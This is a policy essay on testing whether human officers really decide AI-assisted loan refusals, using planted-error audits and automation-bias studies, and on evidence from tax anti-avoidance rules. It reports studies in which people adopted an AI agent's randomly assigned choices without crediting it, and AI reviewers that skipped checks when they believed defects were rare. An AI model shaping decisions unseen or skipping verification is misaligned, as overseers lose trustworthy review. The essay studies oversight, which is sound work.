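*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the decisions that AI companies reserve for humans, such as whether to release a model, by planting deliberately flawed AI proposals and measuring the share that staff override. Similar tests exist elsewhere. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Such tests plausibly overstate performance, according to the paper, because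 people behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues also found that AI companies have stress-tested the software that monitors their AI agents, but that no company has published a comparable test of the people behind it.

### How often reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have run many such tests on volunteers. The results vary too much to give a single figure for loan officers, but they show where review tends to fail.

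*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on people who supervised an AI coding agent. The researchers planted defects that produced no error message, such as a calculation that failed to subtract refunds. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 35 cases they ran a check that could have revealed the defect, but only 26 of those checks led to a fix. Likewise, a log showing that a loan officer opened a payslip would not prove that the officer noticed what was on it.

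*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own, so the study recorded the outcome without the AI for every question. The advice turned 110 wrong answers into right ones and 23 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

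Physicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases. They kept their answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the advice, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. The researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, a lender should not assume that written reasons will make its officers better at catching the model's mistakes. Officers who see the recommendation first may resist it less than these physicians did, because they have no earlier answer to defend.

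Many decisions have no right answer against which to measure an AI's influence, but a recommendation chosen by coin flip can serve instead. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 specialists in causal analysis data about a fictional farming cooperative and asked whether it should expand an advice programme for farmers. The specialists worked with an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip had secretly determined which one the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

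The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had already taken a side, an agent that argued for the other side made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

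This is the clearest recent evidence that an AI can settle a decision while the human sincerely claims to have made it. It also weakens the purpose test, since an officer may honestly explain a decision without mentioning the model. However, KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Adopting an agent's choice between two reasonable methods is also less worrying than adopting its error. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The coin flip did not determine who worked without the agent, so part of that gap may come from differences between the people.

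Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%. The cadets' training may have helped, but it did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people examining tissue images, found an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not increase that rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The sample contained few such errors, so the results on time pressure are weak support for a 72-second review.

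Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

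The effort it takes to disagree with the AI also matters, and the lender controls it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A lender that demands written reasons only for reversals creates the same condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where employers measure staff by their output, overriding the AI should not harm their careers.

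### Staged disagreement

A regulator could easily check a minimum override rate, but lenders could also easily game it. Lender B would already meet a quota of 1%. A lender that fell short could have its officers reverse four refusals a day, choosing applicants just below the cut-off, where nobody can show that either answer is wrong.

A quota would also harm careful lenders. If a model makes only 20 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations, officers who catch all of them have an override rate of 0.2%. To reach 1%, they would also have to reverse 80 correct refusals. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar danger in the EU's AI Act, which could encourage developers to design systems that lead people to overcorrect. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews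 of individual cases.

A test with planted errors is harder to pass by staging, because the officer does not know which files to reverse. A lender could still cheat by warning its officers or by telling them to approve anything unusual, so the inspector should control the files and count mistaken approvals. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 people and eight planted defects, suggests another safeguard. When participants reviewed the AI's plan, the researchers credited them with catching a defect only if the catch could be tied to something the participant had written. An officer who reverses a planted refusal and notes that the model misread the salary has given more evidence of deciding than one who only clicks "approve".

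### When better models leave less to correct

As models improve, officers will have fewer mistakes to find, and an override rate near zero will become normal, making any test based on that rate useless. Tests that use planted errors are less affected, because the inspector can measure the share that officers catch even if the model makes almost no mistakes of its own.

But officers may get worse at catching errors as errors become rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that data labelers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Lender A's mistakes are ten times rarer than that. If an inspector planted hundreds of errors in a short period, mistakes would be more common than usual, so the officers might look better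 at catching them than they normally are.

Trust can have a similar effect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers who believed that 3% of drafts were defective, when the true figure was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Those who knew the true figure always looked something up. The result is only suggestive about human reviewers.

The objection has some force if the law's purpose is accuracy. Suppose a new model reduces the mistakes in 10,000 files from 1,000 to 100, while the share that officers catch falls from 50% to 25%. Uncorrected wrong refusals then fall from 500 to 75, even though the review has become worse. A legislature that cared only about wrong refusals might reasonably let such a lender reduce its review, but it should ask for good evidence first. A lender that claimed an error rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 audited files with no mistakes, by the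 rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*.

If the aim is to keep humans in control, the better AI model is a reason to test the officers more often, because their ordinary work no longer shows whether they can still judge an application.

### The strongest combined test

A single experiment with the lender's own officers can measure both the AI's influence and the officers' ability. No regulator is known to use this exact procedure, but most of its parts come from the experiments above.

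The inspector prepares 200 fictitious files for applicants who deserve a loan and mixes them into 50,000 ordinary ones, about six months of work for one officer at 400 files a day. The officer sees a recommendation to refuse on a random half of the 200 and no recommendation on the rest. The lender also withholds the recommendation from some real files, so that the officer can't identify a test file by its missing recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that withheld AI advice from each of 228 physicians on one randomly chosen case to measure how they performed alone.

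The two approval rates have to be read together:

| Approved without a recommendation | Approved despite a recommended refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 76 of 100 | The officers judge for themselves |
| 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | The officers can judge but follow the model |
| 10 of 100 | 8 of 100 | The officers cannot judge these files, or refuse almost everyone |

The benchmark is the officers' unaided performance, so the regulator does not have to invent a pass mark for all lenders, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Officers must also know that the lender withholds recommendations at random, because they may otherwise read meaning into a missing one. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians became more likely to undertreat patients when an AI gave no prediction.

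Besides planting files, the inspector should have second officers decide a random sample of real files blind. Comparing their decisions with the originals would expose an officer who approves everyone, and can reveal subtler mistakes than those the inspector thought to plant. At least some of the second officers should be people who do not normally work with the model, since those who do may have come to assess risk the way it does.

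The review's effects should determine whether it counts as a human decision. If the officers can judge applications themselves but follow the model anyway, the lender should have people decide the affected applications again, whether or not anyone planned it. Any penalty should depend on purpose, judged by what the managers knew. Managers who find that their officers have slipped into confirming everything and promptly give them more time deserve different treatment from managers who see the same results and raise the daily target to 500 files.

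None of this proves what happened to a particular applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias, although experts could check time stamps for signs of inattention. The burden of proof should therefore stay with the lender. If the lender cannot show that the officer considered an application, it should have someone decide that application again.

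## Whether anti-avoidance doctrines have reduced tax avoidance

Planted files can show whether one lender's officers really decide, but a legislature considering a general clause against paper compliance needs to know whether such clauses change how firms behave. Nobody can answer that for AI decisions yet, because no country is known to have adopted such a clause. Tax researchers can study the question because about thirty countries have adopted or strengthened a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) at different times.

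### Tax rates before and after a GAAR

Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, compared firms before and after their country enacted or strengthened such a rule, and found that tax avoidance fell. It fell under both conventional rules and rules based on economic substance, and among both domestic firms and multinationals. The drop was largest among firms that had avoided the most tax beforehand and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

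An early draft, Cowx and Kerr's *The general anti-avoidance rule* (2020), used 133,783 company-years (one company's accounts for one year) from 17 countries between 1998 and 2017. The main sample left out American companies, which are so numerous that they might have dominated the results.

The draft measured avoidance by the effective tax rate, which is the tax expense in a company's accounts divided by its profit before tax. A company with a profit of $100 million and a tax expense of $22 million has an effective rate of 22%. If the official rate is 30%, the difference may come from avoidance or from a tax relief for research that the legislature wanted companies to use.

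Effective tax rates in the draft's sample averaged about 31%. They were two to three percentage points higher after a GAAR, after adjusting for differences in size, debt, profitability and similar factors. For the company with a profit of $100 million, that means another $2 million to $3 million of tax a year. The published study uses a stronger method than the draft, so these figures are only a rough guide to its result.

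### Why the fall may be due to the GAAR

Suppose effective tax rates rise from 25% to 29% in a country that adopts a GAAR, and from 25% to 26% over the same years in countries without a new rule. Something that affected every country, such as a new accounting standard, probably explains one point of the first country's rise, so researchers would attribute the other three points to the GAAR. This method is called difference-in-differences.

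The published study repeats the comparison for each adoption and then pools, or "stacks", the results. When countries adopt a rule in different years, a simpler calculation can give wrong results because it may compare a new adopter with a country still responding to its own earlier rule. Cowx and Kerr, in *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, a working paper with a similar design, avoid this by comparing each adopting country only with countries that change their rule later or never.

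The method assumes that tax rates in both groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had adopted a GAAR. Its clear strength is that a single company rarely decides when its country legislates. But governments may legislate when tax rates are about to change anyway. Brühne, Jacob and Schütt (2025), in *Technological Changes and Countries' Tax Policy Design*, studied 34 wealthy countries from 1996 to 2016 and found that countries more exposed to technological change in the United States had tighter anti-avoidance rules. New technology also affects which companies make profits and where, so it could raise or lower effective tax rates even without a GAAR.

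Governments also tend to pass several tax reforms together. The draft reports that its results survived controls for three other kinds of anti-avoidance rule, but one of its findings suggests that those controls missed something. Corporate tax revenue was about 0.65% of GDP higher in countries with a GAAR, which is almost a fifth of the sample's average of roughly 3.4%. A rise of two or three points in an effective rate of 31% would increase revenue by a tenth at most. The two samples cover different countries, but the gap is large enough that part of the extra revenue probably had another cause, which may have raised companies' tax rates too.

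*Endogeneity and the economic consequences of tax avoidance* points out that researchers cannot directly observe whether a company meant to avoid tax. A low effective tax rate may result from a clever scheme or from tax breaks the legislature granted, and no study design can remove this limit on the measure.

### Heavy avoiders, weak enforcement and the burden of proof

The draft also divided companies by their effective tax rates in the three years before the GAAR. Rates rose about eight points more for companies that had paid low rates by their country's standards than for the others, whose rates barely changed. A rule against abuse should affect aggressive companies most, so this result is consistent with the GAAR working. But part of the pattern would appear without any GAAR, because many companies with low past rates have them only temporarily. For example, a company may have a low rate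 for a few years because of an unusual tax credit, and its rate will rise when the credit runs out.

The GAAR had more effect where tax enforcement had been weak. Effective tax rates in those countries rose by roughly four to five and a half percentage points, compared with about one point or less elsewhere. The draft measured enforcement indirectly, by how serious business executives thought tax evasion was in their country. Still, a GAAR seems to have partly made up for weak enforcement.

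The results on the burden of proof are the most relevant to a limit on AI decisions, because they bear on whether a lender should have to prove that a human made the decision.

| Who bears the burden of proof | Change in effective tax rates after a GAAR | Largest country in the group |
|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer | Up about 4 to 5 points | China, 67% of company-years |
| Both sides | Up about 6 to 7 points | Germany, 39% |
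| The tax authority | No rise, and possibly a fall of about 1 point | Japan, 74% |

The last column gives a reason for caution about the apparent finding that a GAAR works only if the taxpayer has to prove at least part of the case. Comparing the first and third groups largely means comparing China with Japan. The Japanese rule in the data dates from 2001 and concerned company reorganisations, so it was narrower than most GAARs, while China adopted its GAAR during a major tax reform. The effect was also larger where the two sides shared the burden of proof than where the taxpayer bore all of it, which is odd if the burden of proof explains the results.

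Cowx and Kerr repeated their tests without Japan and reached the same general conclusions. The published study again found the strongest effect where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. This makes sense, since a tax authority that must prove a company's purpose has to rely on records the company wrote. It is reasonable to believe the direction of the effect but not to rely on its size.

### China and Poland

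Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, studied 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found that tax avoidance fell after the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) took effect on 1 January 2008. The same law also replaced separate tax systems for domestic and foreign companies with a single one and cut the main rate from 33% to 25%. Leung and colleagues attribute the fall to the new legislation and the consolidation of Chinese tax law. Because the study covers one country and these changes took effect on the same day, it cannot isolate the effect of the GAAR.

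They also found that having a large international auditor, or directors with tax expertise, restrained avoidance less after 2008 than before. One explanation is that the law had begun to deter avoidance that careful auditors and directors used to prevent. If so, companies with weaker supervision would have reduced their avoidance the most.

The evidence from Poland is weaker. Poland introduced a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in July 2016. *General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR) and the CIT Gap in Poland* (Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski, 2025) tested four correlations between use of the rule and the corporate tax gap, the difference between the tax that companies should pay and what they do pay. The only statistically significant result was that the gap was smaller, as a share of GDP, in years when the tax authority opened more GAAR proceedings.

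That correlation is based on seven yearly figures, from 2017 to 2023. Nobody had measured the gap for the last three years, so the calculation used an assumed gap of 30% of the tax that companies should have paid. With four tests, there is also a fair chance that one will look significant by luck.

The timing is more informative than the correlation. Poland's gap fell from 1.6% of GDP in 2016 to 1.0% in 2018, but the authority opened only six GAAR proceedings in 2017 and 2018. It opened 66 in 2021, after the large fall. The rule may have worked mainly as a threat, with advisers dropping their riskiest schemes before anyone enforced it. But Poland took many other measures against avoidance in the same years, and these could explain the fall equally well. The Polish authority does not publish how much money the GAAR has raised.

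In *More Is Not Always Better*, a review of the EU's rules against tax avoidance, Koch, Rehrl and Spengel (2026) accept that studies of general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) and of more specific rules generally find less avoidance. But they doubt that the newest EU rules raise enough extra revenue to justify the added complexity. That criticism is mostly about the accumulation of specific rules, so it does not count heavily against a GAAR.

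### Other ways firms respond

A company that dislikes a GAAR can invest elsewhere. The working paper on foreign investment examined 12 occasions between 2010 and 2019 when a large or wealthy country adopted or strengthened a GAAR. Afterwards, growth in investment from abroad was 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points lower than in comparison countries. That decline is only about a fifth of the normal variation, because investment between any two countries changes a great deal from year to year. The results were similar when Cowx and Kerr excluded investment that only passes through shell companies, so some real projects probably went elsewhere.

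Companies can also move their avoidance to places the rules don't cover. *The Effect of Global Anti-Tax Avoidance Efforts on Sub-National Profit Shifting* (2026) reports that when international rules tightened, the multinationals most affected expanded in low-tax towns and regions within countries. The study covers international rules generally rather than GAARs specifically, but companies have the same incentive under any rule that blocks one method of avoidance and leaves another available.

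A third response is to influence the officials who apply the rule. *Are General Anti-Tax Avoidance Rules Related to Corporate Bribery?* (2026), a conference paper on 18,800 company-years in China, found more bribery after the government strengthened its GAAR. Companies rarely report their bribes, so bribery can only be measured indirectly. The result is still plausible, because a broad rule gives officials more discretion and companies more reason to pay for a favourable decision.

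### The record in court

Court decisions are easier to count than tax avoidance. In *Corporate Shams* (2012), the law professors Joshua Blank and Nancy Staudt studied how the US Supreme Court decided cases in which the government accused a corporation of abusing tax law. *Nancy Staudt Publishes Study on Supreme Court Tax Abuse Cases* (Silsby, 2012) reports that they reviewed nearly 1,000 tax cases going back to 1909. The government won 61% of the 137 that involved alleged abuse, according to *Odds Favor IRS in Supreme Court Tax Cases* (TaxProf Blog, 2012).

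This win rate covers every kind of alleged corporate abuse, not just economic substance cases, and all the transactions took place before Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. More recent evidence consists of individual cases. The government won *Liberty Global*, and MGO's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand on Economic Substance* predicts that the win will lead the IRS to use the doctrine more aggressively. The government also won *Patel*, as BDO's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand on Economic Substance* notes, but the taxpayer won *Perrigo*.

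Counting the government's wins in economic substance cases can overstate the doctrine's effect. RSM's *Tax Court rejects basis play in Otay* describes a case in which the Tax Court found that a partnership had miscalculated a tax adjustment. The court added that the arrangement lacked economic substance, but the miscalculation was already a reason to rule against the partnership. The count would include this case, though the government might have won it without the doctrine.

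Canada's Supreme Court decided six GAAR cases between 2005 and 2023, and the government won four of them, including *Deans Knight*. One different result would have changed the government's win rate from 67% to 50% or 83%.

Win rates would be a poor measure of success even with hundreds of cases, because the disputes that reach judgment are unrepresentative. Suppose a tax authority challenges 100 schemes. The companies behind 80 of them expect to lose, so they pay without going to court. The other 20 go to court, where the authority wins ten. Its win rate is 50%, although it has defeated 90 of the 100 schemes. If it took only the ten strongest cases to court and dropped the rest, its win rate could rise to 100% without it collecting any more tax.

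A government lawyer's win rate depends on which cases the lawyer gets. Federal Tax Procedure (2025), a blog by a former government tax litigator, explains that new lawyers received easy cases, while the harder ones were often appeals that the government brought after at least one judge had already rejected its position. The blogger's own win rate on those appeals looks poor for that reason. Win rates also leave out the schemes that nobody bought because an adviser warned that a court would reject them, and these may be the biggest successes of a doctrine that deters well.

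### American tax shelters

The American tax shelters of the 1990s and 2000s declined under several kinds of pressure. In 1992 the computer company Compaq bought American depositary receipts for ten million shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum and resold them about an hour later. Holding them entitled it to a dividend on which the Netherlands had withheld tax, and it claimed an American tax credit of about $3.4 million for the Dutch tax.

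The Tax Court disregarded Compaq's trade in 1999 because it lacked economic substance, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2001. The government also lost appeals over the doctrine to United Parcel Service and IES Industries that year. By then a specific statute had stopped trades like Compaq's, which the doctrine had failed to catch. Since 1997 a buyer has had to hold the shares for at least 16 days to claim the foreign tax credit on their dividends, and so takes a real risk that the price will fall.

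The government did better later, winning appeals against Dow Chemical and Coltec in 2006. But Congress had increased the penalties for hiding shelters in 2004, and prosecutors had begun to pursue the firms that sold them. In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG admitted fraud and agreed to pay $456 million. According to prosecutors, its shelters had generated at least $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients and cost the government $2.5 billion in tax. Because the case involved fraud, it was about evasion, and it probably frightened other promoters more than any ruling on economic substance could.

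The Son of Boss tax shelter shows how a doctrine and other measures can work together. The shelter created artificial losses for rich individuals, and by March 2005 the tax authority had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 of them under a settlement offer. The buyers had good reason to settle because they expected courts to reject the losses. But the authority first had to find them, which it did partly by forcing promoters to hand over client lists.

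### Marketed avoidance in Britain

Promoters in Britain also sold avoidance schemes in large numbers. In 2015 the tax authority, HMRC, estimated that £2.7 billion in tax was lost to avoidance of all kinds in 2013–14. Its estimate for 2016–17, published in 2018, was £1.7 billion, and its estimate for 2021–22, published in 2023, was £1.4 billion. HMRC revises its methods, so figures from different editions are only roughly comparable, but revisions alone are unlikely to explain a fall of nearly half.

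Britain's GAAR took effect in July 2013, close to the start of this decline, but it was one of several measures against avoidance. Promoters had been required to disclose many schemes since 2004, and in 2014 Parliament let HMRC demand the disputed tax from users before a court had ruled. That removed one of the main attractions of a weak scheme, keeping the money during years of litigation. In 2017 Parliament added penalties for advisers who enable failed schemes.

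The GAAR's advisory panel published its first opinion on an actual arrangement in 2017, after most of the decline in HMRC's estimates of tax avoidance. The rule could therefore have contributed to that decline only by deterring people in advance. It may well have done so, and the courts' practice since *Ramsay* of reading tax statutes in light of their purpose may have too. But the measures overlapped, so one country's yearly totals cannot show how much each contributed.

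At least one British measure seems to have done little to reduce tax avoidance. Since 2016 large businesses have had to publish their tax strategy, in the hope that public criticism would discourage avoidance. *Qualitative Disclosure as a Tax Enforcement Mechanism* (Xia, 2024) compared British listed companies and found mostly no significant effect. A company can promise responsible behaviour in its strategy without naming any schemes, whereas promoters of avoidance schemes must tell HMRC what they are selling.

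### Measuring the effect of a delegation limit

All the studies of tax avoidance rely on a measure in money, which companies already report for other reasons, but even that measure can be badly wrong. Koch and colleagues describe an estimate that the United States lost $77 billion to $111 billion in 2012 because multinationals shifted profits abroad. When other researchers removed profits that the data had counted twice, the estimate fell to about $11 billion.

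Decision authority has no agreed measure. Lenders could easily report how many officers they employ and how many files those officers sign, but both numbers would rise as soon as a limit took effect, whether or not the officers had begun to make the decisions. The override rate is also a poor measure, because it depends partly on how often the model is wrong. The share of planted errors that officers catch is probably the nearest equivalent to an effective tax rate.

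Researchers could then copy the design of the GAAR studies. Suppose inspectors plant similar files with 40 lenders in each of two states, and officers catch 20% of the errors in both. One state then adopts a general clause against paper compliance. Two years later, officers catch 45% of the errors there and 30% in the other state. The catch rate rose by 25 points in the first state and 10 in the second, so researchers would attribute the 15-point difference to the clause. The regulator needs to begin testing before the clause takes effect, because later results alone wouldn't show whether the first state had always been ahead.

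The tax evidence gives some support for making the lender prove that a human decided, but less than the draft's figures suggest. It gives less reason to expect that a general clause would work for a regulator with few other powers. A GAAR had more effect where enforcement was weak, but even a weak tax authority normally receives a return from companies every year and can demand their records. New York City's regulator could not tell which employers used a hiring tool that its law covered, and a general clause would not have helped it find them.

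A small number of cases under such a clause would not prove that it had failed, since the Polish tax gap fell most when the authority was hardly using its GAAR. A higher catch rate would not prove that humans had regained control of lending, either. A lender could give its officers plenty of time for each application but let the AI choose who sees its advertisements, much as multinationals moved profits to places the rules did not reach. Fewer people would apply, and the officers might decide each remaining case carefully. To notice the change, researchers would have to count the people to whom the AI never showed the advertisements.

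## Uncertainty, litigation and the procedures that contain them

A general clause against paper compliance could change how lenders behave but still cost too much. An honest lender may not know in advance whether its reviews will count as human decisions, and it may spend money on lawyers instead of officers. Anti-avoidance doctrines create the same problem in tax, and tax authorities and legislatures have tried several procedures to limit it.

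### Rules and standards

A rule fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit of 50 km/h does. A standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves much of its content to whoever judges the driver afterwards. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, because the legislature has to settle the details first, but that standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they mean, and so does the court. He also argued that people tend to follow rules more closely, because it costs them less to find out what a rule requires.

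Kaplow's analysis favours rules for conduct that happens often, because the cost of writing a rule is incurred only once. The lender's officer handles 400 refusals a day, or about 100,000 in a year of 250 working days. If detailed rules for reviewing refusals cost £2 million to write and saved £1 of legal and inspection work on each one, the savings at 20 lenders of this size would cover the cost in a year.

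That calculation assumes that nobody rearranges their conduct to fit the rule. Britain once taxed the development value of land, but only if the value in a sale exceeded £50,000. Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules … Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?*, describe how Bowater, a company that wanted to sell land for more than £250,000, avoided the tax. It sold a one-fifth share to each of five sister companies for £36,000, and each sold its share to the buyer for £52,000, making a profit of £16,000. The House of Lords accepted in 1988 that none of the sister companies owed the tax. A law that required ten minutes of human review for any loan above £5,000 would similarly tempt a lender to treat a request for £9,800 as two requests for £4,900.

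David Weisbach, an American law professor, argued in 1999 that tax planning gives tax law a special need for standards. In most areas of law, legislatures can ignore a rare case that a rule handles badly. But tax advisers look for those cases and sell clients plans that exploit them, so a rare case soon becomes common and the legislature has to add another rule. The rules can stay simpler if there is a standard behind them.

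Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, added an efficiency argument based on the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income responds to tax. If a tax rate rises from 30% to 37%, a taxpayer keeps 63 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, which is 10% less. Reported income then falls by about 5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 2% if it is 0.2. Doctrines that block avoidance lower the elasticity, so the government can raise the same revenue with less waste. But Weisbach accepts that the doctrines cannot identify avoidance perfectly and that taxpayers distort their behaviour in response. For example, a company might hold risky shares for a month longer than it wanted to, to show a real economic effect.

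O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, denies that the US doctrine has any basis in economics. A deal that makes a profit only after tax need not waste resources, and O'Reilly finds no reason to expect that denying its tax benefits would make taxation less wasteful. This is a good objection to tests that compare profit with tax savings, because a legislature that subsidises clean energy wants some deals to go ahead even though they would lose money before tax. The objection is less convincing for a scheme that sends money in a circle, where the advisers' fees pay for nothing useful.

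A limit on AI decisions does not raise revenue, so Weisbach's second argument has no direct counterpart. His first argument applies well, because a lender that knows exactly which features make a review qualify can add them to its software and change nothing else.

### The objection that people cannot know their duties

Critics say GAARs breach the rule of law, because people must be able to know in advance what a law requires. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that every law has a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. According to Prebble and Prebble, a GAAR is arguably nothing but penumbra, since a legislature that could list the schemes in advance would ban them. They compare such rules with a 1935 decree in the Free City of Danzig that made it a crime to do anything that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". The comparison is harsh,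 because a taxpayer caught by a GAAR normally loses money rather than liberty, but under both laws people find out where the boundary was only afterwards.

Vagueness can also make a standard useless to the government. While Garfield Barwick was Chief Justice of Australia, the tax authority seldom won a case under the general anti-avoidance rule then in force, because Barwick thought Parliament should state clearly what people owed. In one case, his court allowed a university student who claimed to be a farmer to use a tax relief for farmers' uneven incomes. The student had bought an interest in a farming trust that paid him a dollar a year, and he used the relief to spread his later salary back over his student years. Judges who dislike deciding what counts as a "real" human decision could treat a limit on AI the same way.

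Freedman (2004), in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, replies that certainty is the wrong test, because any system that can deal with avoidance will be uncertain. Freedman argues that a principle enacted by the legislature at least gives judges the authority to develop the law and a framework for managing the uncertainty fairly. Pagone (2009), in *Tax Uncertainty*, holds that tax should be clear and predictable but that certainty is unachievable in practice. If both are right, a legislature has to decide who should bear the uncertainty and how to reduce it.

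The objection is weaker against a clause for lenders, because a lender that wants to be safe can pay for enough human review. Lord Templeman, a British judge, distinguished a taxpayer who really bears the loss or expense that earns a tax relief from one who gets the relief without bearing it. By the same reasoning, a lender that claims to provide human judgement should have paid for some. A lender with nine officers who have ten minutes per file clearly passes this test, and a lender with one officer who has 72 seconds probably fails it. A lender with four officers and good software could not be sure whether it passed.

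### What the uncertainty costs in tax

Litigation over anti-avoidance rules is slow. The Court of Appeal ruled on the Development Securities plan 16 years after PwC devised it, the first judgment on Hilton's hotel came 11 years after the sale, and *Liberty Global* took more than seven years from the transaction to the appeal ruling. A large company can usually wait, and it normally receives interest if it wins a refund, but someone refused a mortgage would gain very little from winning seven years later.

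Companies also pay to record their commercial reasons for a transaction and to get a legal opinion on how likely a court is to uphold it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) writes that recent American rulings, including *Liberty Global*, have expanded the economic substance doctrine towards a GAAR. It concludes that taxpayers now have more need to record a transaction's non-tax purpose at the time they make it. Every company that follows this advice bears the cost, even if no inspector would have questioned its deals.

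Another possible harm is that businesses give up honest transactions. Before Britain enacted its GAAR, the lawyer Graham Aaronson led an official study of the idea. According to the CFO's *The GAAR report* (2011), the bodies that gave evidence feared, "without exception", that HMRC would misuse the rule, especially by threatening to apply it to tax planning that was not abusive.

Prebble and Prebble looked for evidence that GAARs stop legitimate deals. One of them often asked tax professionals at meetings for an example of a legitimate transaction that a client had abandoned for fear of a GAAR, and nobody supplied one. Every case they knew in which a tax authority had used a GAAR also looked like avoidance to an informed outsider. Abandoned deals leave few traces and advisers keep clients' secrets, so this does not prove that no such deals exist, but the people asked had good reason to give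 an example if they had one. The best evidence that GAARs do stop legitimate deals is Cowx and Kerr's finding that foreign investment grew more slowly after countries adopted these rules, though some of the lost investment may have depended on avoiding tax.

#### Penalties without a defence of good faith

An American taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately disclose the transaction. Liability is strict, so neither an honest mistake nor a law firm's favourable opinion is a defence.

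Suppose a scheme would save $10 million and has a 30% chance of surviving in court. If a company that lost had to pay only the tax, the scheme would be worth $3 million on average, before interest and fees. A 20% penalty reduces that to $1.6 million, and a 40% penalty to $200,000. But if the tax authority examines only half of such schemes, the average value rises to $5.1 million even with the 40% penalty. A heavy penalty deters much less when the authority misses many of the schemes.

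Strict penalties also punish people who guessed wrongly about a vague standard, which strengthens the rule-of-law objection and gives taxpayers more reason to dispute whether the doctrine is relevant at all. Britain's GAAR, by contrast, at first had no clear penalties, which the campaigning blog Tax Research UK criticised in *The General Anti-Abuse Rule is a step in the right direction* (2013). Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the cancelled tax advantage in 2016, but HMRC can use the GAAR only against arrangements that nobody could reasonably defend.

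### The UK regulator's cost estimates

Britain's test of meaningful human involvement is a standard, and the draft assessment that the ICO published in March 2026 gives some idea of the uncertainty such a standard can cause. About half of the organisations that used automated decision-making in 2024 said that unclear regulation was a challenge. The assessment also cites a survey in which 37% of British business leaders had no plans to adopt AI, largely because they found the rules unclear. Both findings predate the new test, so they show that firms were already uncertain under the old law. Some business leaders may also have blamed regulation because that was easier than admitting they had no use for the technology.

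The regulator estimates that reading its new guidance will cost each organisation £111, assuming each reads it once, or about £4.9 million in total for the roughly 44,000 businesses it believes use automated decision-making. The main table of its assessment also lists a saving of £4.7 million a year, because firms will need 20% less legal advice, but a footnote attributes that saving to the new Act and not to the guidance. If the footnote is right, the assessment has no monetary estimate of what the guidance itself will save. It also puts no figure on changes to procedures, and its conclusion that the guidance will do more good than harm rests mainly on benefits it has not estimated in money, such as fewer unfair decisions.

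To obey the law, the lender would need eight extra officers at £40,000 each, or £320,000 a year, nearly 3,000 times the cost of reading about the law. Clearer guidance would help a lender that wants to comply, but it would do little to persuade one that wants to avoid the expense.

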